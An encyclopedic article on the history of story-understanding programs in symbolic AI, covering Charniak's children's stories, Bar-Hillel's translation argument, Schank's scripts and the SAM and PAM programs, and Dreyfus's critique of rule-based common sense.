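# Arguments against near-term human-level machine intelligence and the limits of symbolic AI

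## What a machine must know to follow a simple story

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a computer system that can do nearly all the intellectual tasks a person can. Since the 1970s some researchers and philosophers have argued that it is a long way off, and their evidence has included the trouble programs had with simple stories. The early story programs belonged to symbolic AI, in which a program reasons by applying explicit rules to explicit representations that a person can read. Some of the sceptics, above all Roger Schank, had built such programs themselves.

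In his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension*, Eugene Charniak (1972) asked how a person answers questions about very short stories of the sort found in elementary school reading books. In one of them, a girl called Jane is invited to Jack's birthday party and wonders whether he would like a kite. She goes to her room and shakes her piggy bank, which makes no sound.

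Most young readers understand the story immediately. Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who supervised Charniak's thesis, analyzed it in his 1974 memo *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* to work out what those readers must already know.

Jane is thinking about a kite because she needs a present for Jack. To work this out, a reader has to know that guests bring presents to a birthday party, that a present should please its recipient, that presents for children are usually toys, and that a kite is a toy. The reader also assumes, probably without noticing, that Jack and Jane are children and that "he" is Jack. Minsky made much the same list years later in *Understanding Words*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*.

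To understand why the girl in the story shakes her piggy bank, a machine must know that presents usually come from shops, that shops want money, and that children keep their money in piggy banks. It must also know that there are only a few ways to get the money out. Minsky mentions using a key (which most piggy banks lack), breaking the bank (which children hate), and shaking it.

Jane probably cannot buy the kite. Coins rattle, so a silent piggy bank is empty, and a child with an empty piggy bank is unlikely to have savings elsewhere. This conclusion is only probable, since Jane's mother might lend her the money in the next line without the story contradicting itself.

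The story never uses the words "present" and "money" or any synonyms for them, so the reader must supply both ideas. It is unclear what form this knowledge takes. One could infer that the bank is empty from a general principle about hard containers that make no noise when shaken, and Minsky found that quite a few people preferred that account. He thought it missed the point. He argued that children have a specific memory of shaking a piggy bank, and that more of them would go wrong if they had to reason from general principles.

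In another of Charniak's stories, Janet wants Jack's paints. She looks at the picture he is painting and tells him that the paints make it look funny. To understand why she says this, a reader needs to know that people give up things they no longer want, that a remark can change what someone wants, and that people may lie to get what they want.

Charniak proposed a model that generates important questions about a story as it goes along and tries to answer them from stored knowledge of the world. The model relies heavily on small procedures called demons, each of which waits for a particular kind of event. Suppose Jane plans to buy Jack a kite as a present, and a friend tells her that Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. A rule that ties pronouns to the most recent candidate would wrongly take "it" to mean the kite Jack owns. To solve this, Charniak attached two instructions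 to the idea of a present. If there is a sign that someone may not like a present, the program should watch for its return to the shop. If the present is returned, or someone suggests returning it, the program should assume that dislike was the reason. The program can then connect "it" to the kite Jane plans to buy.

The difficulty is knowing how many demons to activate and when to deactivate them. In *Demons*, another section of the same book, Minsky wrote that a reader with too few active demons is slow to understand, while one with too many gets swamped by false alarms. The thesis did not include a large simulation, so it could not show how much of this knowledge a program would need. Minsky called it "basically a study rather than a debugged system". It is therefore better evidence of what a story program would need than of what such a program could or could not do.

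### Why questions became the test

Others, like Charniak, treated answers to questions as the measure of success. *Infants in Children Stories* (1972), an MIT memo that applied his model to stories about babies, defined understanding as the ability to answer questions about the story. *Human and Computational Question Answering* (1977) described question answering as the strongest possible demonstration of comprehension.

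Asking questions is an attractive way to test whether a reader, human or machine, understands a story, because answers can be checked while understanding cannot be observed directly. A question can also be about exactly what the author left out. A program that paraphrases a story may only have swapped synonyms, but one that explains why Jane shook the bank has had to find a reason the text does not state.

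John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, pushed the test further with a newspaper report. Three robbers, dissatisfied with the $1,200 they had taken from a Brooklyn furniture salesman named John Hug, pushed him down a lift shaft and tried to crush him with the lift. Buffer springs stopped the car about a foot above him. McCarthy, in *An Example for Natural Language Understanding and the AI Problems It Raises*, listed 22 numbered questions that an intelligent person or program should be able to answer. Where Mr. Hug lives takes a literal reading of one sentence. Most of the others take more. Who had the money at the end? Did Mr. Hug want to be crushed? What would have happened without the springs? What are the robbers' names and addresses? (The right answer to that last one is that the report does not give them.)

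One of McCarthy's examples shows why ordinary logical deduction from the text is not enough. A reader who is asked whether anyone besides Mr. Hug and the robbers was there during the attack will answer no. That answer does not follow from the report, because another sentence could add a bystander without contradicting it. McCarthy suggested a rule by which a program assumes only the people and things that the story requires. Logicians call this reasoning nonmonotonic, meaning that new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable before.

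McCarthy also separated grammar from knowledge by splitting the task into four parts: a parser that turns English into a simple artificial language with a trivial grammar, a component that builds up the facts of the story, a store of general information about the world, and a problem solver that answers the questions. Both questions and answers would use the same notation as the facts, to avoid the difficulties of English grammar. A perfect parser would solve only one of the four problems. It could translate the statement that the car stopped about 12 inches above Mr. Hug, but the program still could not determine how he felt about it.

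Charniak's stories support the same diagnosis. In one, a goat wanders into the yard where Jack is painting and gets paint all over itself, and Jack's mother asks him whether he did "that". The word "that" doesn't refer to any word or line in the story. She is asking about the paint on the goat, not the goat's presence in the yard. English grammar permits either reading, so a reader has to know something about goats, paint and mothers to tell which one she means.

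The best-known language program of the period avoided the problem by keeping its world small. Winograd (1973) designed a parser with a large English grammar, routines for meaning and a deduction system to work together. His program conversed about toy blocks that a simulated robot moved on a table. A programmer can write down nearly everything that matters about a table of blocks. The knowledge needed to follow a story about a birthday party has no clear limit, because understanding the kite requires knowing about shops, which requires knowing about money, and then about piggy banks and parents.

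By the later 1970s many in the field had concluded that programs needed more knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge* argued that a theory of intelligence should focus on large amounts of well-organised information rather than a few powerful general techniques. The knowledge the programs lacked is now usually called common-sense knowledge, meaning what nearly everyone knows about objects, people and events but rarely says. Because people rarely say it, a programmer cannot simply copy it from a reference book. In a later comment on his 1976 memo, McCarthy judged that, as of 1996, nobody had solved the problems it raised or even substantially reformulated them.

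### The box in the pen

The argument from missing knowledge is older than the story programs. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, applied it to translation in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). In his example, a boy called John is looking for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen," and then we read that John is very happy.

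"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Anyone who knows enough English picks the enclosure without thinking. A translator has to pick too, because most languages use different words for the two. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would let a computer make the choice, except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example.

Warren Weaver had suggested in a 1949 memorandum that a machine could determine the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough of the words on either side of it, a hope that helped launch research on machine translation. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers but not for machines. Readers can tell which kind of pen is meant because they know the relative sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens. A machine that can take in the whole paragraph or book still does not have that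 knowledge.

He supported this with two sentences about an inkstand. A program that chooses the meaning of "pen" from the neighbouring words will correctly choose the writing tool for "The pen was in the inkstand". It will wrongly make the same choice for "The inkstand was in the pen", because both sentences contain the same words.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues suggested giving the machine the knowledge it needed, but he thought this hopeless. The machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and no encyclopedia would be enough, because the facts that people know are in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when needed rather than storing them all. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might one day make the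 same inferences, but knew of no serious proposal for how.

Bar-Hillel (1960) concluded only that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of the question for the foreseeable future, a narrower claim than the title suggests. He did not know how often sentences like the one about the box occur, and he was ready to believe that they are rare in some scientific texts. But as long as they occur at all, a person must correct the machine's output for it to match the work of a qualified human translator. He thought that once people accepted this, they could divide the work sensibly between person and machine. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, the longer report to which the argument is an appendix, he expected commercial translation of this partly mechanised kind in the near future.

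Bar-Hillel also warned against reading too much into partial success. A program might cut the possible renderings of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty, but he said most of the effort would still lie ahead. The last fifth of the work would take many times as much effort as the rest, and a few per cent could never be done. He took a firmer position two years later in Bar-Hillel (1962), counting himself among a growing minority who were fairly certain that unaided machine translation would never approach the quality of a good human translator, even for scientific and technical texts.

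Bar-Hillel showed convincingly that choosing the right meaning of "pen" takes knowledge of the world. He also made the much bigger claim that no imaginable program could have this knowledge, but his only reasons were the size of the encyclopedia it would need and the lack, in 1960, of any scheme for making the inferences. These are reasons to doubt that people could write the knowledge down fact by fact, but they don't rule out a machine that acquires it in some other way.

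### Two claims that are easy to confuse

In 1976, when the story programs were at their height, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon made a strong claim for symbolic AI in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Such a system is anything, such as a computer, that holds symbols as physical patterns, combines them into larger expressions and produces new expressions from old ones. Newell and Simon, quoted in Serendip Studio's *Physical Symbol System Hypothesis*, explain that "necessary" means any system with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a symbol system, and "sufficient" means any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence.

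Neural networks are the main alternative. A neural network is made of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and it learns from examples by adjusting those strengths. Nobody writes its rules, and the individual numbers inside it have no meaning that a person can read off. Connectionism is the view that intelligence can arise this way. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, usually with further training to answer questions and carry out tasks. The chatbots of the 2020s are language models, and they easily handle the examples of Jane's piggy bank and John's toy box.

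The argument from stories often combines two claims. The first is that hand-written symbolic methods are limited, because people cannot write down enough rules and facts for a program to follow an ordinary story. The second is that human-level AI is not near, where "near" means within about ten years of when the claim is made. Evidence from the story programs bears on the first claim. It bears on the second only if we also assume that no other method will supply what those programs lacked within that period.

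Newell and Simon's hypothesis holds, in part, that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence. If that is true, whatever limits symbol systems limits AI in general. Even then, the failure of hand-written programs would not be decisive, because a symbol system might learn its rules instead of getting them from a programmer. Many critics of symbolic AI also cannot use the hypothesis, since they deny that human thought works by explicit rules. If they are right, the brain reaches intelligence by another route, and they need a separate reason to think machines will not take that route soon.

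The main parties to the debate disagree about both claims. The philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle criticized the story programs. Dreyfus thought that everyday know-how cannot be put into rules, and Searle thought that manipulating symbols is not understanding, however good the answers. Schank, who had built such programs himself, came to doubt that thinking machines were near. The builders of Cyc, a vast hand-written store of common sense, and of Genesis, a later story program, held that explicit knowledge was still the way forward. Connectionists favor learning, and some of them accept the scaling hypothesis, the claim that learning systems of roughly known kinds reach general ability when given enough computation and data. Others want neurosymbolic systems, which join a neural network to explicit symbolic components such as a planner or a proof checker.

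## How the script programs worked

In the mid-1970s a group at Yale University tried to give programs the everyday knowledge that simple stories leave out. Roger Schank led the work with the social psychologist Robert Abelson and several graduate students. They observed that people seldom reason about ordinary events from scratch. Anyone who has eaten in a few restaurants knows what happens in them, so a writer can leave most of it out. A program that stored the routine once could use it for every restaurant story. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975), Schank and Abelson proposed "scripts" for mundane situations such as eating in a restaurant and "plans" for unfamiliar ones.

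### Turning sentences into basic actions

A program can compare a sentence with a stored routine only if both are in the same form. Schank had been looking for such a form since the late 1960s, originally for machine translation. He inferred from how easily people translate between languages that the mind holds meanings in a form that belongs to no language. His notation, conceptual dependency, represents the meaning of sentences with a small set of basic actions. Each action has slots for who does it, what they do it to, and where or to whom the thing goes.

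There were eleven basic actions in the version that Riesbeck and Charniak (1978), in *McSAM*, used for a small teaching copy of the main Yale program. (This is the same Charniak who wrote the thesis on children's stories.) Their examples needed only four. PTRANS means that someone moves an object from one place to another, ATRANS that someone transfers possession of it, MTRANS that someone tells somebody something, and INGEST that someone eats or drinks. They translated the sentence "Jack went to the store" as follows:

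`(PTRANS (ACTOR JACK1) (OBJECT JACK1) (TO STORE1))`

Jack appears twice because he is both the person doing the moving and the thing that moves. The numerals identify a particular Jack and a particular store. "Jack walked to the store" and a French sentence with the same meaning would both give much the same result. A programmer can therefore write one rule about PTRANS, whereas a program working directly on English would need a rule for every verb of motion.

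The notation also helped with inference. "Give", "take", "buy" and "sell" all involve a transfer of possession, after which the recipient has the object. Schank (1980) said in *Language and Memory* that a basic action meant nothing in the system beyond the inferences it led to. The program could also use empty slots to work out what information was missing. "I like books" contains no action, but liking a book usually means liking to do something with it. If the dictionary listed books as things people read, the program could fill the gap with reading.

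In one of Schank's examples, someone offers a piece of chocolate and gets the reply "I just had an ice cream cone". The reply means no, although it doesn't contain an explicit refusal. To work this out, a program has to connect wanting the chocolate with receiving it, receiving it with eating it, and eating it with feeling satisfied. The person replying already feels satisfied from eating the ice cream.

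Schank's group went on to link the sentences of whole stories in this way. They allowed actions to result only in states and states to enable only actions, which made the chains, in his words, "both very precise and very cumbersome". Some connections seemed impossible to build from small inferences, such as the one between John entering a restaurant and his paying a bill. Readers make that connection because they have come across the sequence before, and Schank concluded that a program should store the sequence whole.

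There was also a practical reason to use scripts. A program can draw a huge number of true but useless conclusions from almost any sentence. Wendy Lehnert, in *What Makes SAM Run?*, blamed this undirected inference for the failure of earlier systems. With a stored routine, the program can select the conclusions worth drawing.

### Frames and scripts

Minsky had proposed a similar idea in the 1974 memo that analyzed the story of Jane and the piggy bank. He called it a frame, a stored description of a typical object or situation, with slots to fill and default values. His frame for a child's birthday party had slots for the clothes, the present, the games, the decorations and the food. By default, the decorations include balloons and the food includes cake and ice cream. If the guests in a story eat pizza, pizza goes into the food slot, but if the story doesn't mention food, the slot keeps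 its default values.

In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank wrote that many AI researchers liked frames, but that it was unclear whether they agreed on what a frame was. He offered scripts as his own group's version. A script is a stored description of a routine situation, with its roles, props and usual order of events. Schank defined it as a chain of causes, in which each action brings about the conditions for the next.

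The restaurant script was the group's standard example. Its roles are the customer, the waitress, the chef and the cashier, and its props include the tables, the menu, the food, the check and the money. Its entry conditions, which normally hold before the routine can start, are that the customer is hungry and has money. Its results are that the customer is no longer hungry and has less money, and that the restaurant has more money. The scenes come between the entry conditions and the results, and Schank wrote them from the customer's point of view.

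| Scene | What the customer does |
|---|---|
| Entering | Goes into the restaurant (PTRANS), looks for a table (MBUILD), goes to it (PTRANS), sits down (MOVE) |
| Ordering | Receives a menu (ATRANS), looks at it (ATTEND), decides (MBUILD), tells the waitress (MTRANS) |
| Eating | Receives the food (ATRANS), eats it (INGEST) |
| Exiting | Asks for the check (MTRANS), tips the waitress (ATRANS), goes to the cashier (PTRANS), pays (ATRANS), leaves (PTRANS) |

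Three of the basic actions in the table are new here. MBUILD stands for forming a thought, ATTEND for directing the eyes or ears at something, and MOVE for moving part of the body.

Schank took one use of "the" in English as a sign that people use something like scripts. Normally "the" refers to something the reader already knows about. Yet a story about a restaurant can include the sentence "He asked the waitress to yell at the chef" without having mentioned a waitress or a chef before, because readers already assume both from the word "restaurant."

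A script allows more variation than the table shows. Only eating and paying are essential to the restaurant script, and the other steps have alternatives. A customer may order from a waiter or pick up a tray, and may pay at the table or at a till. The larger variations are called tracks. In the fast-food track, for instance, there is no waiter or tip, and the customer pays before eating.

### The burnt hamburger

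The main program at Yale was SAM, short for Script Applier Mechanism. One of its stories is now famous, partly because John Searle built an objection to AI around a version of it. In it, John goes to a restaurant and orders a hot dog. The waiter says they have none, so John asks for a hamburger. The hamburger arrives burnt, and John leaves. The lecture slides *Understanding Connected Text* reproduce the story with six questions and SAM's answers, and describe the parts of the program.

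A parser called ELI first turned each sentence into a conceptual dependency representation. A second component kept track of the people and things in the story and linked words like "John" and "he" to the same person. The script applier then had to choose a script, fit each new sentence into it, and predict what might come next.

SAM selected a script by searching for headers, which are words and circumstances that call the script up. "Restaurant" and "diner" are headers for the restaurant script, and a character's hunger can be one too. The word alone is not enough, as Schank illustrated with a sentence about delivering fuel oil to a restaurant, where nobody is going to eat. In the hamburger story, John is going to the restaurant himself, which is the first thing a customer does, so SAM could call up the script and put John in the role of customer.

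Each later sentence had to match one of the script's events. "He ordered a hot dog" fits the event in which the customer tells the waitress what he wants. The pattern for that event does not specify the food, so the hot dog fills that slot. Matching also settled what some words referred to. A story can mention "the waiter" without introducing him, because the script includes a role for someone who takes orders.

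The code of *McSAM* shows how a script program fills in what a story omits. In its three-sentence sample story, Jack went to the store, got a kite and went home. The word "store" calls up a shopping script with five events, in which the shopper goes to the store, picks something up, receives ownership of it, hands over money and leaves. For each new statement, the program checks the unused events in order until one matches. It then adds that event, and every event it skipped, to its record of the story.

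The first sentence matches the first event. "He got a kite" matches the third, the transfer of ownership, so the program also records the second, that Jack picked the kite up. "He went home" matches the fifth, so the program records the fourth, that Jack gave the store money. The program thus infers that Jack bought the kite, although the story doesn't mention payment.

Most readers would assume the same. But the rule adds skipped events without checking whether anything in the story contradicts them, so this small program would add that Jack paid even if the story opened with the sentence "Kites were free that day." The full SAM handled some exceptions, but only because its programmers had put them into the scripts.

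The hamburger story involves two such exceptions. Besides the usual course of events, the restaurant script included common obstacles, which Lehnert called interferences, and what people do about them. One of her examples is a restaurant that has run out of hot dogs. After an interference, the program predicts either a way round the problem or a consequence of it. John asks for a hamburger to get round the first problem, and he leaves as a consequence of the second. In the script, customers normally pay for their meal before leaving, but they can also give up and walk out.

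SAM could then answer questions from the record it had built. The table lists its answers, slightly shortened, with the source of each.

| Question | SAM's answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Did John sit down? | Probably | The script; the story never mentions a seat |
| Did he order a hot dog? | Yes | The text |
| Did he eat a hot dog? | No, the waiter said the management could not give him one | The text for the refusal; the script for the fact that a customer cannot eat what nobody serves |
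| What did the waiter serve him? | A hamburger | The text for the hamburger; the script for the waiter, since the text only says that it "came" |
| Why didn't he eat the hamburger? | It was overdone | The text for the burning; the script for the link between burning and not eating |
| Did he pay the check? | No, he was angry about the hamburger, so he left | The script; the story mentions neither a check nor anger |

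Only the answer about ordering a hot dog is stated directly in the story. The "probably" is sensible, because John might have stood at the counter. The answer about the check is the most impressive of the six, and it shows the programmers' work most clearly. They had to encode in SAM, in some form, that bad food makes customers angry and that angry customers sometimes leave without paying.

### How SAM chose its answers

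In another restaurant story, a hostess gives John a menu, and someone asks whether the waiter gave it to him. "No" would be true but unhelpful. SAM answered that the hostess did. Lehnert explained this with a rule she called variation over expectation. Every customer expects to get a menu, but who brings it can vary, so the questioner probably wants to know who did.

Lehnert contrasted this with a logical proof. A program could reason that a customer gets a menu only once, that one person hands it over, and that a hostess is not a waiter. It would conclude "no" but could not determine what to add. Lehnert thought that such a program would probably be impossible to build, and that people certainly do not think that way.

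SAM used a small hierarchy of goals to answer questions beginning with "why". In the restaurant script, eating was the main goal. Being seated, ordering, paying and leaving were subgoals, and smaller steps such as getting a menu belonged under them. The program explained a small step by naming the subgoal it served, so the hostess gave John a menu so that he could order. It explained a subgoal by naming the main goal if that was still to come, and otherwise the next subgoal. SAM therefore answered that John went to the restaurant so he could eat, and that he paid the bill so he could leave. The second answer is correct, though most people would also mention that he owed the money. When something had gone wrong, the program gave the interference as the reason, as with the burnt hamburger.

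SAM could also process stories that weren't about restaurants. *Understanding Connected Text* also describes how it handled a news item about a visit to Peking by Enver Hoxha, the leader of Albania, and his wife. According to the item, they arrived at China's invitation, the foreign minister welcomed "the Albanian party" at the airport, and there were talks on economic relations. In SAM's script for official visits, an invitation leads to the guests traveling to the host country, so SAM identified the Hoxhas as the guests and "the Albanian party" as the same two people. It inferred from the word "airport" that they had flown. It also looked for a purpose for the visit and identified the talks as the reason for the trip.

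This is a good result for the symbolic approach. Working out who "the Albanian party" is resembles Charniak's problem with the word "it" in his stories, and the script identifies the party without a special rule for the phrase. The program also summarizes the text and answers questions about it from the same record of events. The result depends on someone having written the script for official visits.

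### When no script fits

Scripts cover only routine situations, which stories are seldom about. Schank and Abelson admitted this in *Plans*, a chapter of their 1977 book, where they said that nobody could put in a script for every possible story. They imagined a script for being stopped by the police for speeding, which would work well for someone who is stopped often. But people also cope with situations they have never been in, so they must have some more general ability.

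Script programs also have trouble with surprises in familiar settings. Lehnert described a customer who orders a hamburger and eats it after the waiter has dropped it on the floor. A person asked why would guess that the customer had not seen it fall. To reach that answer, a program has to recognize that the customer's behavior is odd and then find the assumption that would explain it.

Even noticing that something is odd is difficult. A program has to distinguish smoke coming from a restaurant wall, which is a bad sign, from smoke coming from a steak house's barbecue pit, which means dinner is cooking. Lehnert wrote that the problems of recognizing and explaining unusual events were "far from resolved". The restaurant script also could not explain why John walked to the restaurant or why he chose a hamburger, because those reasons lie outside the script.

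In Schank's example of a story with no script, John wants to become chief supervisor at the plant, and he decides to get some arsenic. Readers see at once what he has in mind, although there is no script for wanting to be a supervisor. The story would make sense in the same way if he wanted to be president of a men's club or king. In Schank's account, these stories share the goal of power and a plan that might achieve it.

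Schank worked out the idea for a simpler case: a hungry bear in a forest where the animals can talk. A bear that always gets honey from the same nest is following a script, but a bear that is new to the forest needs a plan for finding food, getting close to it and taking it. If another animal controls the food, the bear first has to get control of it, and Schank listed seven ways to do so: ask, give a reason, offer a favor, offer something in exchange, steal, threaten or use force.

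Each method has conditions. An exchange works only if the owner wants what the bear has to offer, and a threat works only if the owner fears what the bear might do. The bear chooses a method by considering questions such as whether it is honest and whether it is stronger than the owner. The methods also apply to goals other than food. Schank noted that to "rob" someone is to get control of something by threat, and that offering an exchange is also a way to gain power, as when a politician buys votes.

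Robert Wilensky built PAM (Plan Applier Mechanism), a program based on plans and goals. In one of its stories, John wants money. He gets a gun, walks into a liquor store and tells the owner he wants some money. The owner gives it to him, and John leaves.

The story doesn't mention John robbing the store or threatening anyone, but PAM answered that he got the gun because he wanted to rob the store. It also answered that the owner handed over the money because he did not want to get hurt, and that John left because he did not want to be caught. Schank's scheme makes it fairly easy to see how a program could reach these answers. John has a goal, and someone else controls the thing he wants. A gun is useful for making threats, and a threat works when the owner is afraid. The owner's goal is to stay unhurt, and giving up the money achieves it.

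PAM could also retell the story from John's or the store owner's point of view. In John's version, he needed "some dough" and got himself a gun. In the owner's version, he was minding the store when a man came in and threatened him. SAM's restaurant script used only the customer's point of view, while PAM kept track of what each person wanted.

Plans need far fewer stored routines than scripts do, but they require a different kind of knowledge. *Understanding Connected Text* gives the example of a hungry man. If he takes out the yellow pages, he probably wants to find a restaurant, and if he takes out some ground beef, he is going to cook. If he takes out a copy of *Popular Mechanics*, it is hard to say what he is doing. To tell these cases apart, a program has to know what telephone directories, beef and magazines are used for. There is no obvious end to the list of such facts, and Bar-Hillel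 had said much the same about the encyclopedia that a translating machine would need.

Schank was more hopeful, and thought that a very small number of goals and methods should be enough to describe the plans people use. He had not shown this, and he had chosen bears because the plan for getting power in human society was likely to be complicated. PAM's success with the robbery shows that the approach can work when the program has the relevant goals and facts, but it gives little idea of how many more the program would need for an ordinary collection of stories.

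### A theory of the mind and a way to build one

The Yale group wanted to explain human understanding as well as build useful programs. In the introduction to *Scripts, plans, goals, and understanding*, Schank and Abelson (1977) wrote that people and machines share the serious problem of making sense of what they see, hear and are told. They also thought that the best way to build an intelligent machine was to "emulate the human conceptual mechanisms that deal with language" (quoted from the same book in the Natural Language Understanding Wiki). On this view psychology and engineering were one project, because if people use scripts to understand restaurants, giving a machine scripts is a step toward making it understand them too.

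At first, little evidence supported the psychological half of the argument. Schank wrote in *Language and Memory* that he had wanted his notation to be as psychologically correct as possible, but was not trained to run experiments and had only his intuitions to guide him. Furcy (1999), in *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*, a summary of the 1977 book's first chapters, noted that nobody had tested the proposal psychologically. When the psychologists Bower, Black and Turner tested ideas about scripts, their results helped persuade Schank to revise the theory.

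Schank also admitted that he cared less about whether his set of basic actions was ultimately correct than about whether his students could use it. Their programs had to exchange information, so they needed a shared way to write down meanings. That is a good engineering reason to adopt a notation, but it is not evidence that people think in terms of basic actions such as PTRANS and ATRANS.

Lehnert made a better argument for the psychological value of the programs. She complained that some theorists speculated about memory without looking at anything people do, while experimenters studied tasks that nobody meets outside a laboratory. Someone who writes a program to answer questions about lunch has to specify every step. To handle the question about the waiter and the menu, Lehnert had to work out what makes an answer natural, which she might not otherwise have considered. Writing a program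 like SAM can therefore reveal a problem even if people solve it differently than the program does.

The programs could handle much less than their best answers suggest. An early version of SAM had three ordinary scripts, for riding a bus, riding the subway and eating in a restaurant. The bus script covered only long-distance trips, and the restaurant script had no fast-food track. Every script assumed a single main character. The designers had simplified the scripts mainly to have them ready in a reasonable time for the stories that interested them. SAM's longest story at that stage had nine sentences and took about eight minutes to process.

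The record listed events in a single sequence. This was enough for John's trip to the restaurant, but it could not properly represent a cook making lasagna while a wine steward poured the wine. The designers regarded stories with several main characters or simultaneous events as the most important unsolved problem.

Mueller's *Story Understanding* quotes Lehnert's 1994 recollection that SAM knew only one script in 1975, whereas people have hundreds or thousands. Lehnert added that SAM was "carefully engineered to handle the input it was designed to handle". SAM's answers about the hamburger are therefore good evidence that a program can use everyday knowledge it has been given, but not of how it would handle unfamiliar stories, because the people who wrote the scripts knew which stories were coming.

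The restaurant script, the largest of the three, took up about 64,000 characters. A thousand scripts of that size would come to 64 million characters, roughly as much text as a hundred novels, which a large team could write. The full amount would be larger, because the restaurant script was itself simplified and the estimate leaves out everything a program would need to know about goals, plans and what objects are for, a part for which nobody at Yale had a figure.

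## The philosophers' case: Dreyfus and Searle against the story programs

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that even if a large team wrote a thousand scripts, they would not give a program common sense, because no one can write down the kind of knowledge that scripts leave out. His Berkeley colleague John Searle argued that even if a story program answered every question as well as a person would, it would still understand nothing.

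People often cite the two arguments together, but only Dreyfus's predicts that programs will fail in ways an observer could see.

### What the restaurant script leaves out

Dreyfus had criticized AI since 1965. He drew on Martin Heidegger, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, philosophers who thought that practical involvement with the world comes before any theory of it. He replied to Schank in an introduction written in 1979 and reprinted in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the third edition of his 1972 book.

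Dreyfus objected to the claim that a program with rules for a restaurant game understands stories about real restaurants. He accepted the rules themselves as a simplified version of eating out, just as the rules of Monopoly give a simplified version of the property business. Schank could add a missing dish or a wrong bill to the script, as his group had done with the burnt hamburger, but other things could still go wrong. The jukebox might be too loud, or there might be too many flies on the counter. People can cope with all this because going to a restaurant is part of a wider life of entering buildings, getting things and dealing with other people.

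Schank answered that stories usually mention anything out of the ordinary, so a program can watch for it. Dreyfus replied that this leaves the hard part to the story's writer, who has to understand restaurants to decide which events are odd enough to mention.

Dreyfus then asked questions whose answers are too obvious to include in a story. Was the waitress wearing clothes when she came to the table? Was she walking forward or backward? Did the customer put the food in his mouth or his ear? If the program can't answer, Dreyfus wrote, we feel that its correct answers were "tricks or lucky guesses".

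That is too harsh on SAM, whose answer about the unpaid check followed from stored facts about anger and paying. The questions show how much the script's programmers had left out without noticing. A programmer could add that waitresses walk forward, and Dreyfus could then ask something else. This exchange shows only that the list of missing facts is long. Dreyfus needed a further argument to show that nobody could finish it.

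### The argument step by step

Dreyfus worked out that argument using Charniak's story about the second kite. In the story, a friend warns that Jack already has a kite and will make the buyer take "it" back.

1. A script describes how a routine normally goes and leaves out what everyone takes for granted.
2. To fill the gaps, a programmer has to add rules that hold only when everything else is equal. For example, someone who has an object normally doesn't want another just like it, which is why the new kite would go back to the shop. But this rule fails for dollar bills, cookies and marbles.
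3. The programmer must therefore add exceptions, which have exceptions of their own. One cookie is plenty if it is three feet across, and a thousand marbles are too many for most children, though not for a child who is mad about marbles.
4. Storing whole situations in advance does not end the regress. The program still has to decide which stored situation the present one resembles. If there are well-dressed babies and new toys, is it a birthday party or a beauty contest? To judge the resemblance, the program must know which features matter, but that depends on what the situation is.
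5. People escape the regress because they have a sense of what is normal, which they acquired by growing up among parties, presents and shops. This is bodily and social know-how. Dreyfus compared it to swimming, which people learn by practice without first describing their muscles to themselves.

Dreyfus concluded that common sense is not a set of facts, and that a program consisting only of facts and rules will not have it.

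Almost any everyday rule can produce the same regress of exceptions. Ira Goldstein and Seymour Papert of MIT, who had analyzed the kite story in *Artificial Intelligence, Language, and the Study of Knowledge*, expected the text to supply the exceptions to a program's default assumptions. Dreyfus pointed out that it often would not. A story about a gift of marbles, for example, would not mention that children like to have more than one.

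Still, a program does not need a complete list of exceptions to follow most stories. People misjudge presents too. The regress shows that no set of everyday rules will cover every case, but it does not show how well a large, incomplete set would work.

The last step, from rules to know-how, is harder to establish. Dreyfus relied on an account of skill by his brother Stuart. A beginner at chess follows rules about material and control of the center, while a grandmaster usually sees the right move. The brothers saw no more reason to think that the grandmaster still follows the beginner's rules unconsciously than to think that a child who learned to ride a bicycle with training wheels still uses invisible ones.

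Dreyfus also borrowed an example from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. In a society where exchanging gifts is important, immediately returning an identical object amounts to refusing the gift. The return gift has to be different and come later, but how different and how much later is a matter of style. People who grew up in the society respond appropriately without working it out, and Dreyfus thought only a stranger would need the rules.

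Dreyfus's critics replied that he had described only how expertise feels. A grandmaster's brain might be following rules without the grandmaster knowing it, and introspection cannot settle whether it is. By 1992 Dreyfus accepted that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible. He called it a degenerating research program, meaning one that does well in a narrow area and then stalls as researchers try to extend it.

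### The frame problem

The difficulty of working out which features of a situation matter has a technical counterpart, the frame problem. (The name has nothing to do with Minsky's frames.) The problem first arose in programs that use logic to reason about actions. Suppose a program is given the facts that a kite is red and that Jane carries it home. It cannot deduce that the kite is still red unless it also has a statement that carrying things doesn't change their color. It needs similar statements about the kite's size and shape, and about every other action. A program with a hundred actions and a hundred properties could need nearly 10,000 such statements.

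The obvious remedy is a general rule that things stay as they are unless there is a reason to think they have changed. This is nonmonotonic reasoning, which McCarthy had recommended for his robbery story. Stating the rule so that it always gives sensible results is hard, but Salay, in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, credits work from the late 1990s with solving this logical version of the problem.

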